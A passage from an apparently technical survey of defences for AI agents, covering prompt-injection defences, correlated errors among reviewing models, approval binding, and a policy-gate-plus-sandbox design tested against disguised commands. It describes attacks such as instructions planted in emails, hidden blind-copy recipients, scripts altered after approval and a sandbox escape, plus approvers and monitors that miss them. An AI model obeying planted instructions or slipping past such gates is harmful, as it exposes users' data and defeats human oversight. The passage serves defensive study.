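An agent may satisfy relative security even if it sends the file to a forged address. An attacker who controls the email's contents could present their own address as the accountant's, and the reference agent would also send the file there. The standard measures only the risk added by obeying planted instructions, and this user's request was already dangerous. It also doesn't cover attacks that make an agent act without revealing anything.

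Dongol proved that an agent is relatively secure, whatever its plan, if the software permanently removes every tool that a planted instruction could call, and does so as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text. The proof assumes that each planted instruction causes a single call, that secrets don't affect when the model obeys, and that the attacker can't see the timing of the agent's steps or which calls the software refuses.

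Under this defence, our assistant could not send the file, because it would lose the sending tool once it read the email. Relative security does not measure that loss, since the reference agent loses the tool too. Dongol notes that software that refuses every call trivially meets the standard, so builders have to measure task completion separately.

The results for dual-LLM agents show the same tension. Without tags, the agent leaks if its plan gives the quarantined model private notes along with the email, because text planted in the email can make that model copy the notes into a reply. With tags, the agent refuses both the leaking reply and the honest one, which keeps it relatively secure whatever the quarantined model does, as long as the attacker can't see refused requests.

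### Returning a number instead of free text

A compromise is to let the planner see the quarantined model's answers only if they are too restricted to contain an instruction. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) allows whole numbers, decimals, true or false, and choices from a list the designer wrote in advance. Lists of answers have to be short, because a long series of numbers could spell out a sentence. Allowing free text would defeat the purpose, as it did in the commentary field of Waites's typed system.

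An email address is free text, so the assistant could instead ask the quarantined model for the number of an entry in the user's contact list. With 32 contacts, planted text could affect only which contact receives the file, a choice of log₂ 32 = 5 bits. The attacker's address isn't on the list. A new accountant's address may also be missing, in which case the assistant would have to ask the user.

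FIDES can include the type of an answer in its label, so a policy could accept an untrusted yes or no but refuse untrusted text. Costa and colleagues left this out of their AgentDojo tests because most of the tasks did not need it.

Jacob and colleagues tested typed answers in three kinds of agent:

| Agent | Tasks completed, ordinary | Tasks completed, typed | Attacks succeeding, ordinary | Attacks succeeding, typed |
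|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Meeting scheduling | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Fixing software bugs | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

Restricting the quarantined model's output to fixed data types caused no measurable loss of performance where a few numbers or choices held most of the useful information. The quarantined model scored each product review from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supported the product and on how relevant it was. The shopping agent received the median scores, which a single malicious review can hardly change. The scheduling agent received proposed times chosen from a fixed list.

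Bug reports lost much more information, because the quarantined model could pass on the type of bug and the file and line numbers to examine, but not the reporter's explanation. To recover some of that information, another model that had not seen the report wrote three repair plans, and a judge that had read the report returned only the number of the best plan. The success rate still fell by 23 points with GPT-5.2.

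Typed answers stop planted instructions but still let false information through. An attacker could write a bug report that sends the agent to the wrong file, or fill a shop with fake reviews. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, but their attack figures don't measure it. The researchers used one planted instruction for each kind of agent and counted only whether it achieved its stated aim.

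Untrusted text can also reach an agent later, through stored data. The scheduling system copies the other person's description of the meeting into the user's calendar without showing it to the planner. Any agent that reads the calendar must treat that description as untrusted.

### Attackers who know the defence

AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, but a real attacker can study a defence and adapt. Nasr and colleagues broke twelve published defences this way, most of them in more than 90% of attempts. Those defences mostly relied on a model to recognise or resist bad instructions. Enforced checks should be harder to get around, because persuading the model isn't enough to make a forbidden call run.

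Narisetty and colleagues tested this on Progent, which enforces rules about which tools an agent may call and with what arguments. They ran Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on 24 AgentDojo tasks, three times per condition. The adaptive attack targeted the language model that Progent uses to update its rules, because it was the only part of the defence that injected text could manipulate.

| | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
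|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks succeeding | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did no better than the standard one, but it may have been weak. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the wording meant to get past Progent also made the agent less likely to follow the planted instruction. No attack succeeded on the office tasks, even without a defence, which lowers all three averages. On banking and Slack alone, the success rates were 38.7%, 6.4% and 4.0%. Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

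All four researchers work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools of this kind, and they say the result does not establish that enforced checks withstand a determined attacker. They tested one defence with one handwritten attack, and they did not test CaMeL or FIDES. They suggest next trying an attack that uses only permitted actions. The two attacks that succeeded against Randori already used only permitted actions, since the user's own task called for a payment.

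## How independent a reviewing agent is, and how often it errs

When an agent's permissions allow a harmful payment, a reviewer may still stop it. Software can require the reviewer's approval, but the benefit depends on how often the reviewer errs. A second reviewer helps only if it catches faults the first one missed.

### What a compulsory review buys

Let q be the share of drafts that are faulty, a the share of faulty drafts that the reviewer approves (the false acceptance rate), and b the share of sound drafts that it rejects (the false rejection rate). Out of all drafts, the reviewer approves a share qa that is faulty and a share (1 − q)(1 − b) that is sound. Among the approved drafts, therefore:

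fault share after review = qa / (qa + (1 − q)(1 − b))

Suppose the drafting agent writes 1,000 payment orders, half of them faulty, and the reviewer is about as reliable as the Verifiers in TeamBench, which approved 49% of faulty work and rejected at most 19% of sound work. The reviewer would approve about 245 faulty orders and at least 405 sound ones, so up to about 38% of the approved orders would be faulty.

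The company now adds a second reviewer with the same error rates. If the two reviewers' errors are independent, the second approves 49% of the 245 remaining faulty orders and 81% of the 405 sound ones. That leaves 120 faulty orders and 328 sound ones, so 27% of the approved orders are faulty. If the second reviewer instead tends to overlook the same things as the first, and approves 80% of the 245 faulty orders, then 196 faulty orders remain alongside the 328 sound ones. The faulty share is then 37%, hardly better than with one reviewer.

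The reason is easier to see in odds, meaning the number of faulty orders for each sound one:

odds after review = odds before review × a / (1 − b)

The first review multiplies the odds that an approved order is faulty by 0.49 / 0.81, or 0.60, and an independent second review multiplies them by 0.60 again. The correlated reviewer multiplies them by only 0.80 / 0.81, or 0.99, because it approves faulty and sound orders at almost the same rate. The 37% fault share also depends on the two reviewers wrongly rejecting different sound orders. If the second approved all 405 sound orders that the first approved, the fault share would be 33%.

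A reviewer can reduce the number of bad payments without reducing the fault share. The correlated reviewer stops 49 of the 245 faulty orders, which helps if the company drops rejected orders. But if the drafting agent redoes each rejected order until a version is approved, the company eventually makes a payment on every invoice, and the fault share determines how many of those payments are wrong.

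Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested this second case in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*. They measured verifier gain, the drop in fault share that a reviewer produces, which is 12 percentage points for the single reviewer above. They paired 12 models with each other in every combination and let the solving model try up to ten times for an approval. Verifier gain predicted the actual improvement, and was a better predictor with ten attempts than with three. But the formula treats each new attempt as a draw from the same mix of drafts, which is optimistic if the rejected jobs are the hard ones.

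*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two kinds of organisation whose members sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In a hierarchy, every reviewer must approve a project, while in a polyarchy one reviewer's approval is enough. The table applies both rules to the 1,000 payment orders.

| Arrangement | Faulty orders approved | Sound orders approved | Fault share |
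|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| One reviewer | 245 | 405 | 38% |
| Hierarchy, independent errors | 120 | 328 | 27% |
| Hierarchy, second reviewer passes 80% of the first's false acceptances | 196 | 328 | 37% |
| Polyarchy, independent errors | 370 | 482 | 43% |

A hierarchy suits payments because a fraud usually costs more than a delay, although the hierarchy here blocks about a third of sound orders. A builder can also create a polyarchy by accident, by letting the drafting agent resubmit a rejected order unchanged to new reviewers until one is lenient enough to approve it.

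### Why reviewers miss the same faults

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago. Some hoped to make critical programs reliable by having several people write the same program separately, then choosing the result by a vote among the outputs. They calculated the expected reliability by assuming that separately written programs would fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

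Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers ran each version on the same million random tests and compared its output with that of a thoroughly tested reference program. Twenty-three versions were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight failed. That is about ten times as many shared failures as the versions' individual failure rates would predict if they failed independently.

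About half of the faults turned up in more than one version. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results at limited precision. Knight and Leveson ruled out the specification as the cause, and the shared failures involved programs from both universities. They suggested that people working separately make mistakes in the same places because some parts of a problem are harder than others. They concluded that the method may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, but not that it was useless.

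In the payment example, the reviewers' errors could be correlated simply because some faults are harder to spot than others. Suppose half of the faulty orders contain an obvious fault, which any reviewer approves 10% of the time, and half contain a subtle one, which any reviewer approves 88% of the time. The average is 49%, as before. Two reviewers who judge each order separately will both approve 1% of the obvious faults and 77% of the subtle ones, or 39% of all faulty orders. The second reviewer therefore approves 39 / 49, or 80%, of the faulty orders that the first approved. This happens even if the reviewers have nothing in common, because the first reviewer catches most of the obvious faults and leaves mainly subtle ones.

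Different language models also often make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, which covered 71 models, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

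Even independent models would be expected to choose the same wrong answer more often than random choice predicts, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Such agreement still matters for review. When Elliot Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, the marking model counted mistakes they shared as correct. It overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

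Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converted such correlations into a number of votes. Nine models from seven developers judged how one sentence relates to another, for instance whether it follows from it or contradicts it, on 1,000 items that 100 people had also labelled. If k judges' errors have an average correlation φ, then:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that figure above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two other datasets, the best judge was more accurate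 than the majority vote.

This study counts the label most people chose as the right answer, but people disagreed about many of the items, so some of the 51 shared errors may be defensible readings. Voting also differs from compulsory review because a lone judge who spots the fault is outvoted, whereas in a hierarchy one objection stops the payment.

The correlation can still show what to expect from a second reviewer. If both reviewers approve a share a of faulty orders, and φ is the correlation between their errors on those orders, then:

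P(second approves a faulty order, given that the first did) = a + φ(1 − a)

With a = 0.49 and Kohli's average correlation, the second reviewer approves 69% of the faulty orders that the first approved, and the final fault share is 34%. These figures would be 57% and 30% with Kohli's least correlated pair of judges (0.161), and 80% and 37% with the most correlated pair (0.603). The pessimistic case in the payment example therefore corresponds to a badly chosen pair. Correlations from judging sentences may not hold for payment orders, but the calculation suggests that a second reviewer usually helps, though much less than if the two reviewers' errors were independent.

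Two other studies found strongly correlated errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three developers' models had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on people. These figures aren't directly comparable, because an unexpected event pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but voting could not show which one.

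### Four ways to separate a reviewer from the work

A builder can make a reviewer independent in one respect and not in another. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, distinguishes four respects. For the payment reviewer they would be:

- Context: the reviewer has not read the conversation in which the drafting agent produced the order.
- Model: the reviewer runs on a different language model.
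- Earlier rounds: the reviewer has no memory of having reviewed this order before.
- Rank: the reviewer doesn't answer to the agent whose work it judges.

Song treats the reviewer's other information as a separate choice. A reviewer may see only the finished work or also the request that prompted it. Waites, for example, deliberately withholds material from its source-blind Critic.

Software can keep context, earlier rounds and rank from influencing a reviewing agent by controlling what the agent receives. It can also call another company's model, but it can't ensure that the two models make different mistakes.

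Evidence on how earlier rounds and rank affect reviewers is thin and comes mostly from Song's previous reports. In one, repeated rounds of review raised the number of false alarms by 62% without finding more errors. In another, a small pilot with a worker, a verifier and a director in sequence, the later agents merely agreed with the conclusions they could see. The pilot doesn't show whether rank caused this, because the later agents might have deferred to any earlier verdict, whatever the rank of the agent that wrote it.

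### Does a fresh session help?

Song's *Cross-Context Review* (2026) tested separation of context. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 10 pieces of code, 10 technical tutorials and 10 presentation scripts in Korean. Five errors were then planted in each of the 30, making 150 in all. One error made a piece of code count Saturdays as working days. The same model then looked for errors under four conditions, with three runs of each.

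The score was F1, which combines precision P (the share of reported problems that match a planted error) with recall R (the share of planted errors that the reviewer finds):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

| Review by the same model | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, finished work only | 37.2% | 25.0% | 23.7% | 28.6% |
| Same session that produced the work | 25.7% | 28.6% | Excluded | 27.1% |
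| Fresh session, work and original request | 23.8% | 20.8% | 26.9% | 23.8% |
| Second review in the same session | 18.7% | 22.5% | 23.9% | 21.7% |

The first version of the paper reported, from a test of only the first run, that a fresh session beat all three alternatives. For the reanalysis of October 2026, Song audited the records and found that 92% of the findings in one same-session run appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Song excluded that run, unable to confirm that the findings were the model's own output. Without it, the lead of a fresh session over the same session is 1.5 points and not significant (p = 0.26). The lead would have been significant if the run had been included, so the original claim depended on data that nobody can verify.

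Reviewing in a fresh session clearly beat a second review in the same session (p = 0.004), so asking a model to look again in the same conversation seems to be a poor use of a second review. Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of context, because many of the fresh-session reviews were in English and most of the others were in Korean.

The language affects the scores, because a program matched each finding to the planted errors partly by comparing its words with a Korean description. The program may have missed correct findings written in English. It could also credit a finding that cited the right line for the wrong reason, and it counted real errors that nobody had planted as false alarms. The low scores are therefore a poor measure of how good the reviewers were in absolute terms, and small differences between reviewers' scores deserve little weight.

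### Does a different model help?

The October study added reviewers from two other companies, OpenAI (GPT-5.4) and Google (Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash). On its own, GPT-5.4 scored 32.3%, not significantly more than a fresh session of Claude. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 24.0%, less than Claude reviewing in the same session.

One fresh Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 planted errors (56.7%), while two fresh Claude reviews together found 64 (42.7%). The 14-point difference was significant (p = 0.006). Song compared equal numbers of reviews but didn't match the amount of computing they used.

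This result doesn't show that the difference between the models caused the gain, because GPT-5.4 also found more errors than Claude. GPT-5.4 found 64 by itself, as many as both Claude reviews together, while Claude's three runs found 56, 37 and 29. Song also compared the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews on 29 of the pieces. The mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the GPT-5.4 pair found 76, a gap of 4 percentage points that was not significant.

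Researchers would need to have both models write and both review to separate capability from independence. If GPT-5.4 were just the better reviewer, it should find more errors than Claude in both models' work. If independence mattered, each model should do relatively better on the other's work. Song proposes such a design, but Claude wrote everything in the existing data.

The two models' mistakes were also far from independent. GPT-5.4 missed 57% of all the planted errors, but 69% of the ones Claude missed (65 of 94). Both models found the same 35 errors, when about 24 would be expected if they were independent. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the share of errors found by at least one model only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

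Using a different model as the reviewer also introduces new false alarms. By a rough keyword count, 9% of the false alarms from the other companies' models came from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. In most of these, the reviewer said that a real tool or feature of the model that wrote the work didn't exist. A payment reviewer with the same weakness might reject an invoice from a supplier founded after the reviewer's training data ended.

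Song also checked the main result against published outputs from another benchmark, in which models looked for errors in 900 answers. A mixed pair of reviewers found 0.5 points more of the faulty answers than a same-model pair (95% interval −1.2 to 2.2). The check neither confirms nor refutes the main result, because the models date from early 2024 and the two same-model reviews differed only in their prompts.

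Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine sets of problems. Models improved results most when they reviewed answers from a different model family, and least when they reviewed their own. Models that were better at solving the problems were also more likely to approve wrong answers from themselves or their own family. One possible reason is that newer models already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from the Qwen3 family, but in only 1% to 2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families.

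This comparison keeps the reviewers the same, which Song's does not, but it changes whose work they review. A strong model's answers contain fewer errors than a weaker model's, and the errors it does make are likely to be on the hardest problems, where any reviewer would struggle. The pattern is a good reason to prefer a reviewer from another family, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how much the difference in family contributes.

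### What happens after a rejection

A rejection is useful only if it leads to a better answer. Tanveer (2026) tracked the outcome of each rejection in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted 100 olympiad mathematics problems and got 52 right. A reviewer then accepted or rejected each solution. After a rejection, Flash-Lite read the criticism and revised its solution once, and the revision became the final answer.

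Three models reviewed the same 100 solutions: OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and the model that wrote the solutions. Llama could solve almost none of the problems. Each reviewer received only the problem and the end of the solution, so the comparison varies the model but not the context.

| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Final accuracy |
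|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 41 of 48 | 18 of 52 | 9 | 3 | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 of 48 | 1 of 52 | 12 | 0 | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 of 48 | 0 of 52 | 0 | 0 | 52% |

Self-review produced one useful repair for every 6.6 rejections, while review by gpt-oss-20b produced one for every 2.3. Only review by gpt-oss-20b led to a statistically significant improvement, but its final accuracy was not significantly higher than that of self-review (p = 0.24). Review by Llama, which also came from a different model family, changed no final answers, so using a different model isn't enough if that model can't review well.

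Self-review mistakenly rejected correct answers 18 times. The solving model kept its answer in 15 of those cases. In the other 3, it followed the criticism and ended up with a wrong answer. Self-review would have done more harm if the model had followed criticism more often.

Tanveer concludes that builders should care more about whether a reviewer's rejections are right than about how many errors it detects. That holds when a rejection leads to a revision that nobody checks again. The review formula ranks the reviewers in the opposite order when a system releases only approved work. With self-review, the system would release 41 answers, of which 7 (17%) would be wrong. With gpt-oss-20b as the reviewer, it would release 72, of which 21 (29%) would be wrong. A company that makes large payments might prefer self-review, the harsher of the two, if people could handle the 59 cases it rejects.

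These results come from one solving model and 100 problems with numerical answers. A usage limit caused 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews to fail, and Tanveer counted those as acceptances. Tanveer notes that this can only have lowered the number of errors gpt-oss-20b caught. It may also have hidden some cases where gpt-oss-20b would have wrongly rejected a right answer.

The self-reviewer's strictness also fits poorly with the idea that models favour their own work. It caught 85% of its own errors, far more than the reviewer from another model family caught. Whether a model is too lenient or too strict with itself seems to depend on the model and the task, so builders have to measure both error rates for the pair of agents they plan to use.

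### Layered critics in a commercial product

Few studies report how reviewing agents perform in everyday use. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a financial analysis product with more than 50 agents. Some agents write code to process a customer's data, and critics can veto the result and send it back for another attempt. The critics and the writers use models from different companies. A code critic and a chart critic check the work in progress, and an output critic then checks the result against criteria set in advance.

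The paper covers 522 sessions with customers. It sorts each session by the layer that resolved it:

| Layer | Sessions resolved | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| No correction needed | 130 | Not applicable |
| Code critic | 337 | 86.0% of 392 |
| Chart critic | 7 | 1.8% of 392 |
| Output critic | 7 | 14.6% of 48 |
| None: the user rejected the result | 41 | Not applicable |

Vijayaraghavan and colleagues report a success rate of 92.1%, which is the share of sessions in which the user did not reject the result. A session therefore counts as a success even if the user overlooked a wrong total. This could well happen, since people working with agents in TeamBench approved most results that the grader failed. Most of the errors counted are cases in which a critic intervened, whether or not the critic was right. They acknowledge that they could not measure false rejections, so neither a nor b in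 the review formula is available.

The catch rates are also hard to interpret. The chart critic's 1.8% is its share of all 392 sessions that needed correction, including those with no faulty chart, so it may have caught nearly every faulty chart or hardly any. The output critic is credited only with cases that the earlier critics didn't catch, which are probably harder, so its lower rate doesn't show that it is a worse reviewer than the code critic.

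Vijayaraghavan and colleagues multiply the layers' failure rates, on the assumption that the layers fail independently, and get 7.8%, which they say matches the 7.9% of sessions that users rejected. But the match is guaranteed, because the rates come from the same counts:

392/522 × 48/392 × 41/48 = 41/522

The 392s and 48s cancel however correlated their judgments are, so this calculation can't show whether the critics are independent. To test that, every critic would have to judge the same pieces of work separately, and each piece would need a known right answer.

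The paper's examples suggest that the code critic caught some errors that took no independent judgement to find. In one session, the system matched nine invoices to an expense report, and the critic noticed that the extracted data lacked invoice numbers, dates and totals. Ordinary code that checks for empty fields could have detected this just as well.

In the closest thing to a controlled comparison, a single agent found a known $40 discrepancy in that task in 6 of 10 trials, and the team found it in 18 of 20. A difference this large could easily arise by chance in so few trials (Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.14). The team also took two to four times as long. Asking the single agent to verify its work made its results worse. It switched to a wrong answer in 3 of 5 trials that had started with the right one. All of the paper's authors work for Isotopes AI, which built the product.

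## Tying an approval to the exact action that runs

Even a reviewer that never makes a mistake can't protect the system if the agent doing the work can bypass its verdict. In the payment system, the releasing agent might send an order before the reviewer has answered, or reuse an earlier approval for a new order. The drafting agent might wait for approval and then change the account number. The review is only advisory unless software blocks every payment whose exact order has not been approved.

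Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) argue in *Approve What, Exactly?* that an approval offers protection only if a compromised agent cannot produce it and it covers exactly the action that runs. European payment rules already require the second condition for online payments. The code a customer enters is valid only for the amount and payee the customer saw.

Many agent toolkits do not ensure that the action that runs is the one that was approved. Kodathala and colleagues tested eight approval mechanisms. Three ran only the approved action, four let somebody substitute a different one after approval, and the last allowed this only for someone who could edit its stored sessions. In their simulations, attacks that changed the action or reused the approval always succeeded when an approval covered a whole run or session, but never when it covered one exact call.

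### One file deletion from request to log entry

In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Qishuai Jing built a system around both conditions and measured its parts separately. The system puts four roles between the agent and the operating system: a planner drafts actions, a policy gate checks them, an executor carries them out, and an auditor reviews the log on a schedule. The gate is ordinary code with a file of 17 rules, so its decision on a given action doesn't depend on which model proposed it.

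Suppose the agent wants to delete an old report. The request would pass through the system like this:

1. The planner writes a structured request: an operation from a fixed list (delete), the full path of the file, and any other arguments in a set format. It also saves the script that will do the deleting.
2. The gate checks the request against its rules and returns ALLOW, ASK or DENY. ASK means that a person has to approve, and if nobody answers in time, the system records a denial.
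3. The gate records a digest of the saved script with its approval. A digest is a short fingerprint computed from a file's bytes, and changing any byte changes it.
4. Just before running the script, the executor computes the digest again. If the agent has edited the script since the approval, the two digests differ and nothing runs.
5. The executor runs the script and records the approval as used, so a second attempt with the same approval fails.
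6. The system adds the verdict, the execution and the outcome to a log that the agent can't write to. The auditor later looks for unresolved entries.

The executor's two checks amount to this rule:

run only if digest(script now) = digest(script at approval), and the approval is unused

With a structured request, the gate does not have to work out what a shell command would do. But the system also accepts raw commands, and the gate has to recognise dangerous ones from their text.

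*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) proves that no model output can get a denied action past such a gate if the checker is correct and every action passes through it. Testing is still needed to establish whether the rules deny the right actions.

### What each layer blocked

Jing's benchmark has 313 cases: 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 dangerous operations in disguise, 31 attempts to alter an approved action or misuse an approval, and 32 deliberate faults such as a missing policy file. The disguises include unusual ways of writing a path and harmful commands hidden among harmless ones. Five of the disguised commands could never run on the test computer, so the main results use the other 117.

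| System | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Altered actions and misused approvals blocked | Ordinary tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 115 of 117 (98.3%) | Not applicable | 0 of 54 |
| Simple gate that matches command text | 51 of 117 (43.6%) | 2 of 27 | 0 of 54 |
| Full design without the byte recheck | 36 of 117 (30.8%) | 19 of 31 (61.3%) | 0 of 54 |
| Full design with the byte recheck | 36 of 117 (30.8%) | 28 of 31 (90.3%) | 0 of 54 |
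| Full design in a sandbox | 9 of 117 (7.7%) | 28 of 31 (90.3%) | 6 of 54 (11.1%) |

The byte recheck made a large difference against the attacks it was designed for, which alter the action after approval, but it had no effect on disguised attacks because they change nothing after approval.

The sandbox accounts for the drop from 36 successful attacks to 9. It limits where a process can write, however the command is worded, so it stopped many disguised commands that the gate's rules had missed. Jing attributes this gain to the operating system, not to the four roles. No variant in the benchmark had the sandbox without the gate, so the results can't show how much the gate adds to an agent that already runs in a sandbox.

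The last row is also based on a model of the sandbox's behaviour, not on runs in the real sandbox. When Jing ran 94 of the disguised commands in the real sandbox, 66 gave a usable result, and 5 of those (7.6%) had an effect. That rate is close to the benchmark's 7.7% only by coincidence, because the model had not predicted that any of those five commands would take effect. Three of the five deleted files inside the workspace, where the agent could already write, and one deleted a decoy file outside it, which was a real escape.

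In a cleaner test, 88 of the commands were tried with the sandbox on and then off. Forty-five ran only with it off, and none ran only with it on. Turning off the sandbox also removed an approval step, but that step had stopped few commands in the earlier run, so the sandbox probably caused most of the difference.

The headline figure excludes openly dangerous operations. On those, the deployed system has a false-allow rate of 23.0% (17 of 74), which is worse than its rate on disguised attacks. Some of the 17 may be cases that the gate referred to a person, since Jing counts a referral as an execution. In tests that deliberately broke the system, it stopped safely in 87.5% of cases.

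The model of the sandbox first refused 11 ordinary tasks. Jing reviewed them and found that five only read files, which the real sandbox allows. That left six refusals, the 11.1% in the table. Because Jing reviewed only the refusals, this correction could lower the figure but not raise it. These six refusals occurred because the gate permitted work in the temporary folder, but the sandbox permitted writing only in the session's working folder. A builder could avoid many such refusals by giving the gate and the sandbox the same list of permitted folders.

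### Telling a model to ask first

The simpler alternative is to require approval through the prompt. Jing instructed three models to get explicit approval before any dangerous action, then had each judge 150 of the cases five times. The table shows each model's majority decision, except in the last column, which gives the share of individual calls.

| Model | Disguised attacks permitted | Ordinary tasks stopped | Asked for confirmation on ordinary tasks |
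|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 53 of 59 (89.8%) | 1 of 30 | 28.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 56 of 59 (94.9%) | 0 of 30 | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59 of 59 (100%) | 0 of 30 | Not reported |

These figures count a request for confirmation as an execution, so a model that followed its instructions perfectly, asking for approval before every dangerous action, would have a 100% execution rate. Jing chose this rule to represent an agent that grants its own requests. It is a reasonable worst case, but it measures how often a model refuses outright, which the prompt didn't ask it to do.

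GPT-6 Astra's results show how much the rule matters. The model never refused, but it asked for confirmation in 32.7% of its 750 calls (about 245). The 59 disguised attacks account for 295 of the 750. Depending on how many of the confirmation requests fell on those attacks, the model approved anywhere from about 50 (17%) to all 295 of the attack calls without asking. The published totals don't narrow this range.

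The rule also inflates the models' scores on ordinary tasks, because it counts a needless request for confirmation as a completed task. DeepSeek's model asked for confirmation on most ordinary calls and still got a perfect score, although in a real deployment somebody would have to answer those requests.

Jing applies the same rule to the gate's ASK verdicts, so the rule treats the models and the architecture alike. But the models were tested on 59 disguised attacks and the architecture on 117, and Jing runs no significance test between the two samples. The architecture's 7.7% was also measured with a sandbox that the models didn't have. The 30.8% for the design without the sandbox is a fairer comparison with the prompted models, and the gap is still wide.

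The models were also inconsistent. Even at the setting meant to make output most repeatable, all five runs agreed in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, depending on the model. A company that tested a prompted rule only once per case could easily get a misleading result.

### What approvers do when an agent asks

How likely a request for confirmation is to end in execution depends on who answers it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so that figure alone is little evidence of how users handle dangerous ones. In a separate experiment, the company gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and replaced one prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) stopped it. The share fell to about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or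 more prompts.

People did better in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a study in which 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent copied raw invoice rows into a file and asked to send that file to the auditor. The request looks harmless unless the approver knows how the agent made the file.

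Participants approved 55.0% of unsafe requests when they saw a conventional prompt, and 43.3% when they also saw the exact arguments. The rate fell to 32.5% with the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps, and to 24.2% when the screen stated the combined consequence of those steps. However, the results don't rule out the possibility that stating the combined consequence had no effect.

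Participants in Hossain and colleagues' study had more reason to expect trouble than Anthropic's testers did. Half of the requests they saw were unsafe, and judging them was the whole task. Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command while working on something else, which is closer to ordinary work. Anthropic published its figures to justify replacing the prompts with its own automated check, so an outside replication would be useful. On this evidence, Jing's rule is only slightly too harsh for a tired user clicking through prompts, and much too harsh for an attentive, well-informed one.

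Many users stop answering approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't explain what the command would do to the files.

Models also approve bad actions when they see the wrong information. Kodathala and colleagues had 15 current models act as approvers on 23 attacks. In one attack, the agent's call emailed a report to the user's boss, as requested, but also blind-copied a stranger, which the agent's description left out. All 15 models approved the email when they saw the description, but refused it when they saw a card that separate software had generated from that call.

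The models caught 30% of all the attacks from the agent's description and 98% from the card. The first figure is low partly because several descriptions were designed to give no sign of the attack. The card also led the models to refuse 16% of harmless requests. In most of those refusals, the models cited dummy text that the researchers had used in place of real message bodies. Without those cases, the refusal rate would have been about 2%.

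A model can therefore serve as a gate if software controls what it sees and enforces its decisions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a separate model that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but none of the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue for its own request. The separate model blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented, a question fixed rules would also struggle with.

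### When the approved file stays the same

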